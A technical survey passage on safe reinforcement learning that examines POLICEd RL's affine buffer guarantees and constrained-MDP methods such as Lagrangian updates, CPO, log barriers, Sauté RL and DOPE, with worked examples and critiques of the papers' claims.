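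POLICE moves these crossings out of one chosen convex region, which the user describes by its corners. In each training pass, it does the following for every layer in turn:

1. Calculate each neuron's sum at all the corners.
2. Find the sign that most corners share.
3. If some corners have the opposite sign, shift the neuron's bias just far enough to bring them to the majority side.
4. Pass the corners through the corrected layer and go on to the next one.

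For example, if a neuron's sums at four corners are 3, 2, 1 and −0.5, the algorithm raises the bias by 0.5 so that none is negative. Any point in the region is a weighted average of the corners, so the neuron's sum there is the same weighted average of the corner sums and cannot be negative either.

The network is therefore exactly affine in the region throughout training, but it can still be nonlinear elsewhere. Balestriero and LeCun found that the extra calculations slowed training by a factor of 1.4 to 6.6. After training, the shifts become part of the ordinary biases, so the network runs at full speed.

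### The buffer and the corner check

Bouvier and colleagues write the constraint as Cs ≤ d, where s is the list of state variables and C is a row of weights. The buffer is the set of states where Cs lies between d − r and d. A system that moves continuously must cross the buffer before breaking the constraint, so it is enough to show that Cs never rises there.

The policy is affine in the buffer, but the dynamics usually are not. The number ε measures how far they are from affine. In this section f gives the rate of change of the state, ṡ = f(s, a). A value of ε is valid if there are matrices A and B and a vector c such that

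|C f(s, a) − C(As + Ba + c)| ≤ ε

for every state s in the buffer and every permitted action a. The policy μ must then satisfy the repulsion condition at every corner v of the buffer:

C f(v, μ(v)) ≤ −2ε.

The proof has three steps:

1. At a corner, Cs changes at a rate of at most −2ε. The affine model is wrong by at most ε, so its predicted rate there is at most −ε.
2. With an affine policy, the model's predicted rate is an affine function of the state. At any point in the buffer, it is a weighted average of the predictions at the corners, so it is also at most −ε.
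3. The true rate differs from the prediction by at most ε, so it is at most zero everywhere in the buffer.

Suppose a robot's commands set its velocity along a corridor, between −1 and 1 m/s, and it must not pass the 10 m mark. The floor slopes unevenly, which adds between 0 and 0.2 m/s depending on the position. The buffer runs from 9.5 m to 10 m, so its two ends are its only corners. The model "command plus 0.1 m/s" is off by at most 0.1 m/s, so ε = 0.1 is valid. The policy must therefore command −0.2 m/s or less at both ends. Because the policy is affine in the buffer, its command is also −0.2 m/s or less everywhere in between. The predicted velocity is then at most −0.1 m/s and the actual velocity at most 0, so the robot cannot move forward in the buffer.

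In a simulator with time steps of length δt, the corner condition becomes C(s' − s) ≤ −2εδt. The buffer must also be wide enough that the system cannot jump over it, so r must be at least the largest increase in Cs that the policy can cause in one step from any safe state. With steps of 0.1 s, the robot in the corridor advances at most 0.12 m per step, so its half-metre buffer is wide enough.

### Whether a suitable policy exists

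Training cannot succeed if no affine policy satisfies the condition. In the buffer, the policy has the form μ(s) = Ds + e, so the question is whether some matrix D and vector e satisfy two requirements at every corner v:

- C((A + BD)v + Be + c) ≤ −ε
- Dv + e is a permitted action.

If each action has only a lower and an upper limit, both are linear in D and e, so the question can be answered quickly by linear programming. The matrices A and B and the vector c come from fitting a linear model to sampled transitions.

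If the constraint has relative degree one, the action affects the rate of Cs directly, and a strong enough constant push meets the first requirement. The second requirement determines whether the system can push that hard. With a higher relative degree, CB = 0 and the action does not appear in the first requirement. That requirement can hold only if the system moves away from the constraint by itself, so the method in this form cannot make the car brake for the wall.

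Bouvier and colleagues call the linear problem equivalent to finding a policy that meets the repulsion condition. That is slightly too strong, because a solution guarantees a true rate of at most zero at the corners, not −2ε. Safety still follows, since the second and third steps of the proof use only the model's rate of −ε.

### Training and the pendulum

Training alternates between two phases. In the first, an ordinary algorithm such as PPO learns the task, with some episodes starting inside the buffer. In the second, the simulator runs for a single step from the corners, and the policy receives a penalty wherever the repulsion condition fails. Each phase tends to undo some of the other's progress, so they repeat until the policy earns enough reward and satisfies the condition at every corner. The user must be able to put the simulator into any chosen state, which is the strongest form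 of access.

A network usually keeps its actions within their limits with a curved final function, but the policy would then no longer be affine. Cutting off large values could also create a bend in the buffer. Bouvier and colleagues instead penalise actions that are out of range. Because the policy is affine in the buffer, if the actions at all the corners are within the limits, so are the actions everywhere else in it.

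The first test of POLICEd RL used a simulated cart that balances a pole. While the pole leaned between 0.1 and 0.2 radians to one side, it was not allowed to tip any further, so its angular velocity θ̇ had to stay at or below zero. The force on the cart directly affects the pole's angular acceleration. Sampled transitions gave estimates of r ≈ 1.03 and ε ≈ 0.7, so the angular acceleration at the corners of the buffer had to be −1.4 rad/s² or lower. Over five runs, both POLICEd RL and ordinary PPO with the same penalties learned to balance the pole for the full 1,000 steps. The POLICEd policy met the condition throughout the buffer by episode 1,180, while the PPO policy never did.

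The paper concludes that a pole starting with a negative angular velocity never reaches a positive one, but this is true only while the state stays within the ranges the buffer covers. Once the pole swings back below 0.1 radians, the theorem no longer applies, and the pole may later return to the buffer's range of angles while tipping outwards.

The practical goal is to keep the angle itself within 0.2 radians, which is a constraint of relative degree two. The POLICEd policy kept it there from a wider range of starting angles and velocities than PPO did, although the theorem does not cover constraints of this kind.

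### The robotic arm

In the second experiment, a simulated arm with seven joints had to bring its hand to a target just below a forbidden box. Bouvier and colleagues ran each trained policy for 500 episodes from random starting positions. TD3 is a standard algorithm that they also used to train the POLICEd policy. CPO limits expected cost, and PPO-Barrier learns a barrier function together with the policy.

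| Method | Reached the target | Reached it without a violation | Episodes without a violation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLICEd RL | 93.4% | 93.4% | 100% | −16.2 |
| PPO-Barrier | 100% | 86.2% | 86.2% | −41.3 |
| CPO | 2.0% | 2.0% | 89.9% | −96.7 |
| TD3 | 75.8% | 12.0% | 28.4% | −45.2 |
| TD3, trained without a penalty for violations | 99.8% | 48.8% | 53.4% | −45.7 |
| POLICEd RL, trained without that penalty | 48.0% | 41.6% | 41.6% | −70.1 |

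POLICEd RL was the only method with no violations, and it learned from about 150,000 simulated steps, compared with 250,000 for PPO-Barrier. The paper describes the method's lead in safely completed episodes as 40%, but the lead over PPO-Barrier is only about 7 percentage points. The last row shows that an affine policy is no safer by itself, since more than half of its episodes contained a violation without the penalty. The affine form only makes safety easy to check, and training still has to produce a policy that passes the check.

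The theorem also does not cover the arm's perfect record, because it applies to a single flat boundary and the box has six faces. According to the dimensions in the paper's appendix, the lower faces of the box and the buffer are at the same height, so there is no buffer underneath, on the side where the target is.

Testing the corners is also difficult. The arm's state consists of seven joint angles and three hand coordinates, so a box-shaped buffer has 1,024 corners. Because the joint angles determine where the hand is, most corners combine angles with a hand position they cannot produce, and no simulator can start there. The evidence for the arm is therefore statistical. It completed 500 episodes without a violation, which puts the failure rate below about 0.6% with 95% confidence.

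### Constraints with inertia

The first paper left constraints of higher relative degree to future work, and Bouvier and colleagues addressed them a few months later. For the pole, the original buffer would have to exclude every state in which the pole is still tipping towards the limit. Their new buffer includes these states, and the policy slows the pole down within it before the pole reaches the limit.

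Let y be the constrained quantity and y_max its limit. The buffer starts at y_min, where y may rise at a speed of up to ẏ_max. The permitted speed falls in a straight line to zero at the limit:

ẏ ≤ β(y_max − y), with β = ẏ_max/(y_max − y_min).

With relative degree two, the action controls ÿ, and the policy must satisfy a dissipation condition at every corner:

ÿ ≤ −2ε − βẏ.

The same averaging argument shows that ÿ ≤ −βẏ throughout the buffer, so the sum ẏ + βy never rises there. The sum starts below βy_max and therefore stays below it, which is equivalent to the speed limit above. For a relative degree of three or more, the method applies the same rule to each further derivative.

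In the pendulum experiment, the angle θ must not exceed 0.2 radians. The buffer starts at 0.1 radians and admits speeds of up to 1 rad/s, so β = 1/0.1 = 10 and the speed limit is θ̇ ≤ 2 − 10θ. On a plot of speed against angle, the buffer is a triangle with corners at

- 0.1 radians and 0 rad/s
- 0.1 radians and 1 rad/s
- 0.2 radians and 0 rad/s.

The cart's position ranges from −0.9 to 0.9 and its velocity from −1 to 1. Each of the triangle's 3 corners combines with the 4 pairs of extreme values, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 corners in all. Bouvier and colleagues prove that, with suitably chosen lower bounds, the first factor follows the Fibonacci sequence as the relative degree grows. It is 3 for degree two, 5 for degree three and 8 for degree four.

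A linear fit gave ε = 0.53, so the angular acceleration must be at most −1.06 rad/s² at the eight corners with zero speed and at most −11.06 rad/s² at the four corners with a speed of 1 rad/s.

Suppose the pole enters the buffer at 0.1 radians and 0.9 rad/s. Since θ̈ ≤ −10θ̇, its speed after t seconds is at most 0.9e^(−10t), which is about 0.33 rad/s after 0.1 s. Integrating this bound from the moment of entry shows that the pole moves at most another 0.09 radians, so it never leans beyond 0.19 radians.

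This theorem is stated for continuous time and has no counterpart to the rule about jumping over the buffer. The argument still works for the pendulum with steps of 0.02 s if the simulator updates the angle and the speed from their rates at the start of each step, because θ̇ + 10θ cannot rise. The argument would need to be checked separately for other ways of calculating a step.

In the simulations, none of the POLICEd trajectories that entered the buffer crossed the limit, while some of those from ordinary PPO did. The training encouraged both policies to meet the dissipation condition. But the paper assumes that the POLICEd policy meets it when illustrating the theorem, and does not report the accelerations at the 12 corners.

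The braking car shows how conservative the straight speed limit can be. Its dynamics are affine while it moves, so ε = 0. At 4 m/s with maximum braking of 2 m/s², the condition requires 4β ≤ 2, so β can be at most 0.5 and the buffer must start at least 8 m from the wall. This is twice the true braking distance, the same as with the linear safety index in the previous section. With an 8 m buffer, the policy a = −v/2 passes at all three corners. With a 6 m buffer, the condition would require braking at 2.67 m/s², and no permitted policy could meet it.

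### Landing the shuttle

The second test is a simplified space shuttle, which the policy controls through its angle of attack. This angle enters the equations through sines and cosines, so the usual barrier-function methods, which need the control to enter linearly, do not apply directly. The shuttle starts at 500 feet with a speed of 300 to 400 ft/s and descends at an angle of 10 to 30 degrees. A soft landing requires a vertical speed of at most 6 ft/s.

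The constraint is that the altitude must not fall below zero. The buffer covers the last 50 feet and allows a descent of 100 ft/s at the top, so β = 2 and the permitted descent in ft/s is twice the altitude in feet. The buffer contains only descents of at least 6 ft/s, so it ends at 3 feet, where the permitted descent has fallen to 6 ft/s. If the rule applied all the way to the ground, the shuttle could never land. A trajectory that obeys the rule leaves the buffer slowly enough for a soft landing, and the theorem does not cover the last few feet.

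All the POLICEd trajectories that entered the buffer reached these conditions, while the PPO policy crashed. The shuttle can start out descending at up to 200 ft/s. Slowing it to 100 ft/s before it reaches 50 feet depends on ordinary learning and isn't guaranteed. The paper also gives no value of ε for the shuttle, so the result is a successful simulation rather than a worked proof.

### The problem of ε

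Both theorems are correct as conditional statements, and everything in them except ε and r is easy to check. The value of ε must be at least the model's worst error anywhere in the buffer, but a finite sample gives only a lower bound on that error, as it does for a Lipschitz constant.

If the true value for the pendulum were 0.6 instead of 0.53, a policy that barely passed at the corners could still produce an angular acceleration of +0.14 rad/s² inside the buffer when the pole is at rest. A pole leaning at almost 0.2 radians could then tip past the limit.

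Bouvier and colleagues acknowledge this in both papers. They recommend overestimating ε, since any larger value is also valid. This is reasonable engineering, but it leaves open how large an overestimate is enough, and a very large ε makes the corner condition impossible to meet. They list finding an upper bound for general high-dimensional systems as an open problem.

Bouvier, who co-developed POLICEd RL, argued earlier in *Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that learned safety certificates hold only in states where someone has checked the network. POLICEd RL answers this objection for the policy network, because the network's form in the buffer is known exactly, but the objection still applies to the environment.

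A smoothness assumption would make it possible to prove an error bound for the whole buffer from samples. Suppose the model's error for the pendulum has a Lipschitz constant of 10, measuring distance by the largest difference in any one variable. If the samples are 0.02 apart, every state is within 0.01 of one of them, so the error can exceed the largest sampled value by at most 0.1. Covering the buffer takes at most 5 × 50 × 90 × 100 = 2.25 million samples, which is feasible with a fast simulator. If the largest sampled error is 0.53, then ε = 0.63 is a proven bound, and the corner conditions tighten only slightly, to −1.26 and −11.26 rad/s².

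This works because the second paper defines ε for one fixed policy, so the samples need to cover only the four state variables. The first paper's definition also covers every permitted action. For the arm, that makes 17 variables, and even ten values of each would require 10^17 samples. Sampling also requires knowing the Lipschitz constant in advance.

Sudden contacts are a particular danger. In the first pendulum experiment, the cart bounces off the ends of its track at −1 and 1, abruptly changing its velocity. Bouvier and colleagues knew this, so they stopped the buffer at −0.9 and 0.9. In an unfamiliar simulator, a similar contact could lie inside the buffer, in a region too thin for random samples to hit. The buffer width r has the same weakness because it depends on the largest possible step from any safe state, which Bouvier and colleagues also estimate from samples.

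### Leaving the buffer by another side

The theorem for constraints with inertia covers only trajectories that enter the buffer below its speed limit, and only until they leave it by another side. A pole that reaches 0.1 radians at 1.2 rad/s, for example, has no guarantee. It may already be impossible to save, or the policy may not have learned how to save it.

Some exits from the buffer are harmless. If the pole stops and swings back, it leaves in the safe direction. If it then tips outwards again from an angle below 0.2 radians, it re-enters at zero speed, and the guarantee applies again. An exit through the cart's variables is more serious. Catching a falling pole requires pushing the cart in the direction of the fall, which can take the cart's velocity above 1 while the pole is still tipping. The policy is then outside its affine region, where its actions are unconstrained.

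Bouvier and colleagues say the user should choose these other bounds wide enough to include every trajectory that needs protection. But the dynamics are usually less affine over a wider buffer, which raises ε. The buffer must also be small enough for one affine rule to work throughout.

### Several constraints, and safety during training

Keeping the pole from falling requires two buffers, one on each side, but POLICE handles only one region. In *mPOLICE*, Ataei, Cheong and Butscher (2025) explain why simply adding a second region fails. If all the neurons have the same signs in both regions, the network is affine in both regions and everywhere between them. For the pole, the policy would then follow a single affine rule over its whole working range, including the upright position.

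The method gives each region a pattern of signs that differs from every other region's in at least one neuron. Finding the best patterns is NP-hard, so the method uses simple rules, such as a majority vote in each region, and flips a few signs if two patterns coincide. Shifting the biases is no longer always enough, so the method also changes the weights as little as possible. As before, the finished network runs at normal speed.

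This removes an obstacle that Bouvier and colleagues named in both papers. But mPOLICE constrains only the network's outputs and does not prove that the controlled system stays safe. It also uses penalties in training to enforce the requirements at the corners, so someone would still have to check the repulsion condition there after training.

Neither version of POLICEd RL guarantees that the system stays safe during training or that training will ever produce a policy that passes. In the arm experiment, the simulator blocked every move that would have taken the arm into the forbidden box. A real arm would need a separate safety system to do this. Bouvier and colleagues name safety during training as a goal for future work.

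*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from a different line of research, describes a method that offers protection during training, which POLICEd RL lacks. It extends RSGF-RL, an algorithm that satisfies its constraints with high probability throughout learning and converges to a critical point, where small changes to the policy bring no further improvement. Policies trained in simulation with the extended version worked on real humanoid and flying robots without further training. The constraints apply to whole trajectories, for example as a limit on total cost or on the probability of a violation. The method does not provide the certainty that POLICEd RL would if ε were known.

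## Constrained optimisation: limits on expected cost

POLICEd RL restricts the form of the policy. A more common approach leaves the form free and changes the goal of training. It treats the task as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which each step brings a cost c as well as a reward r, and looks for the policy π that

maximises J_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d.

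E stands for the average over all possible episodes, and d is the budget. The discount factor γ gives later steps less weight, unless it equals 1.

### Putting a price on cost

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to charge the policy a price λ, which is never negative, for each unit of cost above the budget. Training then maximises the Lagrangian,

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

If a policy exceeds the budget, a large enough λ makes this expression arbitrarily low. If it stays within the budget, the expression is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the reward. The policy that maximises the expression under its least favourable λ is therefore the best policy within the budget.

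Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the algorithm learns it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a price that rises when cost exceeds the budget and can fall when the policy is cautious. PPO-Lagrangian, a common version, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. For each action taken, estimate how much more reward and how much more cost it brings than the policy's average from that state. Call these A_R and A_C.
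3. Make actions with a high A_R − λA_C more likely.
4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)), where J_C is the batch's average cost and α is a step size.

These steps require only the ability to restart the environment, not equations, a learned model or saved states. But λ rises only after the agent has incurred the costs, so the algorithm cannot prevent them. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) points out that such methods guarantee the constraint only for the policy they converge to.

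Suppose the braking car always starts from the same state and has two policies to choose from. Braking in time earns 10 per episode. Coasting earns 14 but always ends in a crash, which costs 1. Coasting is the better choice as long as λ is below 4. Let the budget be 0.01, α = 0.1 and γ = 1, with λ starting at 0 and 100 episodes in each batch. If training always switches to the better policy at once, it proceeds like this:

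| Batches | Policy | Crashes | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–41 | coast | 4,100 | 4.059 |
| 42–101 | brake | 0 | 3.999 |
| 102 | coast | 100 | 4.098 |
| 103–201 | brake | 0 | 3.999 |
| 202 | coast | 100 | 4.098 |

From batch 102 on, one batch in every hundred consists entirely of crashes, so the long-run average is one crash per hundred episodes, exactly what the budget allows.

A neural network changes its behaviour more gradually, but λ can still adjust too slowly. Achiam and colleagues trained a four-legged robot that kept roughly to its cost limit until it learned to run, at about iteration 350. Its cost then shot up faster than λ could adjust. On simpler tasks, starting with λ = 1,000 kept the cost within the limit but could greatly reduce the reward.

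Several methods try to make λ respond better. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the cost as a quantity to regulate, as a thermostat regulates temperature. Its update rule generalises both the ordinary rule, which accumulates the excess cost over time, and an earlier rule based on a PID controller, which also reacts to the current excess and its rate of change.

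Another remedy is the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess cost, so the policy is penalised more heavily even before λ has risen enough. In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026), this kept λ steadier and reached the safety threshold much faster. It added no computing time on Safety Gym, where training took 10.5 seconds with the standard Lagrangian and 10.1 seconds with the augmented one, both built on the learning algorithm SAC. The paper's own method, which generates actions with a diffusion model, took 28.6 seconds.

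*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to set a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state. It compares Lagrangian methods, all built on SAC, on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The augmented version learned safe policies with high rewards on all eight, and had fewer violations during training than a multiplier network with the conventional update. It still had some violations because these improvements change how quickly training responds to a violation but don't rule violations out.

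### Limiting the size of each update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an algorithm by Achiam and colleagues, is designed to keep the expected cost of every intermediate policy close to the limit. Before each update, it predicts the next policy's cost from data recorded with the current one.

The prediction is difficult because the next policy will visit different states. CPO uses the current policy's states instead, which is a good approximation if the two policies are similar. It therefore limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities to at most δ. Among the policies in this "trust region" whose predicted cost fits the budget, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which describes a successor method, notes that such predictions need samples only from the current policy. Like PPO-Lagrangian,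 CPO therefore needs no model of the environment.

If CPO solved this problem exactly, the next policy's cost would be at most

d + √(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest extra cost, averaged over the new policy's actions, in any single state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the bound is 1,400 above the budget. If a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, no policy can cost more than 1, so the bound says nothing. Reducing the excess to 0.01 would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻¹³, and the policy would barely change. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that guarantees the original limit, but they reject it for practical use because its steps would be too small.

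The practical algorithm also approximates reward and cost as linear in the policy's parameters and the divergence as quadratic, which makes λ quick to calculate from scratch at each update. It then shortens the step until the estimated cost is within the limit. If the policy is so far over the limit that no permitted step would bring it back, CPO uses that update only to reduce the cost.

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO with a point mass, a four-legged robot and a humanoid with 102 state variables, on tasks such as running in a circle that extends beyond the safe area. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and held it there, whereas the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot it. When they used a fixed penalty instead, the results were very sensitive to its size. With a penalty of 1, the four-legged robot incurred huge costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to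 earn any reward.

An agent that holds its cost at the limit satisfies the constraint of a CMDP, but if the cost counts crashes, the agent is crashing as often as the limit allows.

### What a crash budget permits

If a thousand cars each make ten trips a day under an undiscounted limit of 0.01 crashes per trip, they can crash 100 times a day without exceeding it.

The best policy under this budget may even include actions that are certain to cause a crash. In the example with two policies, always braking earns 10. Coasting with probability 0.01 in each episode, and braking otherwise, earns an average of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 14 = 10.04, with an expected cost of exactly 0.01. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, note that a CMDP may have no optimal deterministic policy.

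In a deterministic environment, an expected-cost limit is equivalent to a hard constraint if the policy is also deterministic and the start state is fixed. Only one run is then possible, so the expected cost equals its actual cost. If each crash has a cost of 1, any budget below 1 rules out crashes.

Discounting can let a policy that always crashes satisfy a limit on expected cost. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 459 has a discounted cost of just under 0.01. At ten steps per second, a car that crashes 46 seconds into every drive would therefore comply with a limit of 0.01.

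Even in a deterministic environment, if the starting state is random, a policy can meet a limit on expected cost and still be certain to crash from some starting states. Suppose a policy brakes in time from all but the fastest 1% of starting speeds, and always crashes from those. It meets a crash budget of 0.01. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports this kind of behaviour with a simulated double pendulum. CPO and a Lagrangian method met the limit on average by favouring the task from some starting states and safety from others. A few runs had about as high a cost as those of an agent trained without any limit.

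Randomness in the policy has the same effect, and algorithms such as PPO choose actions at random to explore. An engineer can switch off this randomness after training, but this produces a different policy, whose cost may differ from the average measured during training.

### Why a budget of zero is hard to learn

In theory, a budget of zero amounts to a hard constraint. But Lagrangian methods and CPO learn about danger from recorded costs. Once a policy has stopped crashing, every cost in a batch is zero, whether the car stopped 3 m or 3 cm from the wall. The reward still favours driving further, so training pushes the policy towards the wall until crashes reappear.

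The multiplier λ also cannot fall when the limit d is zero, because its update adds α(J_C − d), which is then never negative. If random exploration always leaves a small chance of a crash, λ keeps rising, and the policy can become far more cautious than necessary. In the Safety Gym comparison described earlier, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO still incurred costs at a limit of zero.

Achiam and colleagues make the cost signal less sparse by adding a second cost, the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, which they estimate with a learned model. In a deterministic simulator with save-and-restore access, one could instead run the current policy forward from each state and check whether it enters an unsafe state. The learner would then receive a cost several steps before the violation, but the policy would still have to reach unsafe states in the simulator to learn from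 them.

### Log barriers

Instead of raising a price after the cost has exceeded the budget, a log barrier makes it increasingly unattractive to get close. Training maximises

J_R(π) + (1/t) × log(d − J_C(π)),

where a larger t makes the barrier steeper and closer to the limit. The logarithm falls towards −∞ as the cost approaches the budget. Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO), an algorithm from 2020, works this way.

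In the car example, let p be the probability of coasting. The objective is then 10 + 4p + (1/t) × log(0.01 − p), which is largest at p = 0.01 − 1/(4t). With t = 100, the car crashes in 0.75% of episodes instead of the permitted 1%. The barrier leaves some of the budget unused, so the policy is slightly worse than the best one allowed. *Exchange Policy Optimization Algorithm for Semi-Infinite Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of penalty methods in general and classes IPO as one of them.

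A log barrier can keep the expected cost J_C within the budget d throughout training if the initial policy is already below the limit and the algorithm is given the policy's current expected cost and a bound on how quickly it can change. If changing the policy's parameters by a distance r changes J_C by at most Lr, any step shorter than (d − J_C)/L stays within the budget. For example, if d − J_C = 0.0025 and L = 10, the bound guarantees this only for steps shorter than 0.00025.

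The current cost is hard to measure when starts or actions are random. After a hundred episodes without a crash, the crash rate could still be almost 3%, well above a limit of 1%. With a deterministic policy and a fixed start, one run gives the exact cost, but a count of crashes then jumps from 0 to 1 as the parameters change, so no finite L exists. The cost would have to vary smoothly, for example as a measure of how far the car goes past a line in front of the wall. The budget also cannot be zero, because even a perfectly safe policy would then give log 0.

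### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Sootla and colleagues want every episode to stay within its budget, not just the average episode. Their method, Sauté RL, adds a variable z to the state to track how much of the budget is left. It starts at z = d, and after each step

z' = (z − c)/γ.

The division compensates for discounting. The agent receives its normal reward while z is zero or positive, and a large penalty at every step once z is negative. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then train a policy in the modified environment, and the policy can become more careful as its budget runs low.

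Sootla and colleagues first prove that, in deterministic environments, the constrained problem and the modified one have the same optimal policies when the penalty is infinite. For random environments, they prove that if an optimal policy for the modified problem has a finite expected return, it stays within the budget with probability 1. Both theorems describe an exact optimum, but in practice training uses a finite penalty n and may not find the optimum. Sootla and colleagues state that their method does not address violations during training.

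For a hard constraint, a violation costs 1 and the budget is zero. The variable z then shows only whether a violation has occurred, and Sauté RL becomes an ordinary penalty method. (The published implementation divides each cost by d, so it would need a small change.)

Determinism makes it easier to choose a penalty that makes violations score worse than safe behaviour. Suppose episodes have a fixed length, rewards are undiscounted, and total rewards before any penalty lie between 0 and R. From a fixed start, a single penalty larger than R gives every run with a violation a score below zero, which is worse than any safe run. In a random environment, a policy that violates the constraint once in a thousand episodes loses only a thousandth of the penalty on average, so the same penalty may be too small to rule that policy out.

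A penalty that is large enough in theory can still cause trouble in training. On the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that exceeded the budget, but the number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems.

Each method was trained five times, and each resulting policy was tested on 100 runs. In a task where a pendulum had to swing upright with a safety budget of 30, every Sauté RL run stayed within the budget, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods exceeded it in some runs. On Safety Gym, a few Sauté RL runs also exceeded the budget, despite the theorem. The pendulum budget limits how far into the unsafe region the pendulum goes and how long it stays there, so staying within budget does not show that the agent can avoid the region entirely.

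### Limiting the violation at every step

An ordinary cost limit lets harmless steps compensate for a harmful one. If a robot may incur an average cost of 0.1 per step, nine steps with zero cost offset a tenth with a cost of 1. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, prevent this by adding up only the amount by which each step's cost c exceeds a threshold τ, max(0, c − τ). With τ = 0.1, the tenth step counts as a violation of 0.9, regardless of the earlier steps.

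Their algorithm starts by assuming that every state is safe. It records which states it has seen follow each action. It marks the known unsafe states and works backwards from them, marking any state from which every action could lead to a marked state. It then chooses the most rewarding action that is not known to lead to a marked state. The algorithm is similar to the barrier-learner, but it also works with noisy cost readings and earns reward while it learns.

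Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and T the total number of training steps. With high probability, the total violation during training is at most of order

√(ST) + S²AH²,

apart from logarithmic factors. The average violation per step therefore tends to zero, although the total does not. The theorem assumes a finite table and at least one policy that avoids every unsafe state from the start. Xiong and colleagues also prove that any algorithm whose rewards stay close enough to the best safe policy's must incur violations of order √(ST) in some environment.

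The √(ST) term comes from noise in the cost readings. If the readings are exact, one visit shows whether a state is unsafe, so noise no longer causes repeated violations. The other term counts surprises, in which an action leads to a state not yet on its list of next states. Up to S²AH surprises can occur, each followed by at most H violating steps. In a deterministic environment, each action in each state has only one outcome, so at most SAH surprises can occur.

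For the earlier table of 5,000 states and 3 actions, with episodes of 100 steps, this reduces the term from 7.5 × 10¹¹ to 1.5 × 10⁸. The simple list of known crashes gave a limit of 15,000 for the same table. The new bound is looser because it treats each time step separately and allows for violations throughout the rest of an episode, whereas the limit for the list is based on episodes that end at a crash.

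### Exploring from a safe baseline policy

Some algorithms keep the expected cost within its limit throughout training by starting from a baseline policy known to be safe. In DOPE, Bura and colleagues combine optimism about reward with pessimism about cost. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For the first K₀ episodes, run the baseline policy and count what each action leads to.
2. Before each later episode, use the counts to calculate intervals for the unknown transition probabilities, rewards and costs.
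3. Add a surcharge to the estimated cost of rarely tried actions and a bonus to their estimated reward.
4. Using the most favourable transition probabilities within the intervals, find the policy with the highest estimated reward whose cost, including surcharges, fits the budget. Run this policy for one episode.

The bonus encourages exploration, and the surcharge is large enough to cover the possible difference between the favourable model and the true environment. With probability at least 1 − 5δ, where δ is chosen in advance, every policy used in training meets the limit on expected cost. The total reward lost during learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode tends to zero.

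This guarantee is stronger than CPO's, but it requires a finite table and a baseline whose expected cost C_b is strictly below the budget d. The length of the initial phase, K₀, is of order S²AH⁴/(d − C_b)². No baseline can have an expected cost strictly below a budget of zero, so the theorem does not cover hard constraints.

DOPE also makes little use of determinism. One of the test environments has three states in a ring, two actions (move on or stay) and episodes of six steps. The budget is 3 and the baseline's expected cost is 0.6. Ignoring constants and logarithms, K₀ is about 4,050 episodes. The transitions are deterministic, so trying each of the six state-action pairs once would reveal them all. But DOPE does not assume determinism, and its intervals still allow for outcomes that it has never observed.

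In 20 runs in this environment, none of DOPE's policies exceeded the limit on expected cost, while a comparison algorithm without pessimism far exceeded it. DOPE also lost less reward than an earlier method that combined optimism and pessimism, because that method relied on its baseline for much longer.

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, extend this approach to environments with too many states for a table. They assume that m known features describe every state-action pair, and that each transition probability is a weighted sum of these features. Their algorithm also uses a penalty weight λ, but sets it before each episode. It searches for the smallest λ at which a pessimistic estimate of the expected cost meets the limit, repeatedly halving the interval of candidate values. If even the largest permitted λ fails,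 it runs the safe baseline.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the algorithm uses during training meets the limit. The theorem assumes a fixed starting state, a single constraint and a baseline policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit. "Episode-wise" safety means that the policy chosen for each episode has an expected cost within the limit. Because the policies are stochastic, an individual episode can still exceed the limit, even in a deterministic environment.

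The assumption about features is also very restrictive in a deterministic environment. The transition probabilities form a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and one column for each next state. Each row contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the matrix has as many linearly independent rows as there are different next states. A model with m features can produce at most m linearly independent rows, so it needs at least one feature for every state that an action can lead to, which removes its advantage over a table.

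### Infinitely many limits

Some tasks need a separate limit at every point of a continuous region. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that must spray enough pesticide on every part of a field and finish quickly. Checking only a few points could leave untreated patches between them.

Exchange Policy Optimization starts with a small set of limits and trains a policy to satisfy them. It then searches for a limit that the policy exceeds by more than a tolerance η, and stops if it finds none. If it finds one, it adds that limit to the set, retrains the policy and drops any limits whose Lagrange multipliers have fallen to zero.

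They prove that this process ends after finitely many rounds. The final policy exceeds no limit by more than a tolerance η and earns at least as much reward as the best policy that satisfies all the limits exactly. The bound on the number of rounds is proportional to 1/η², so making the tolerance ten times smaller makes the bound a hundred times larger.

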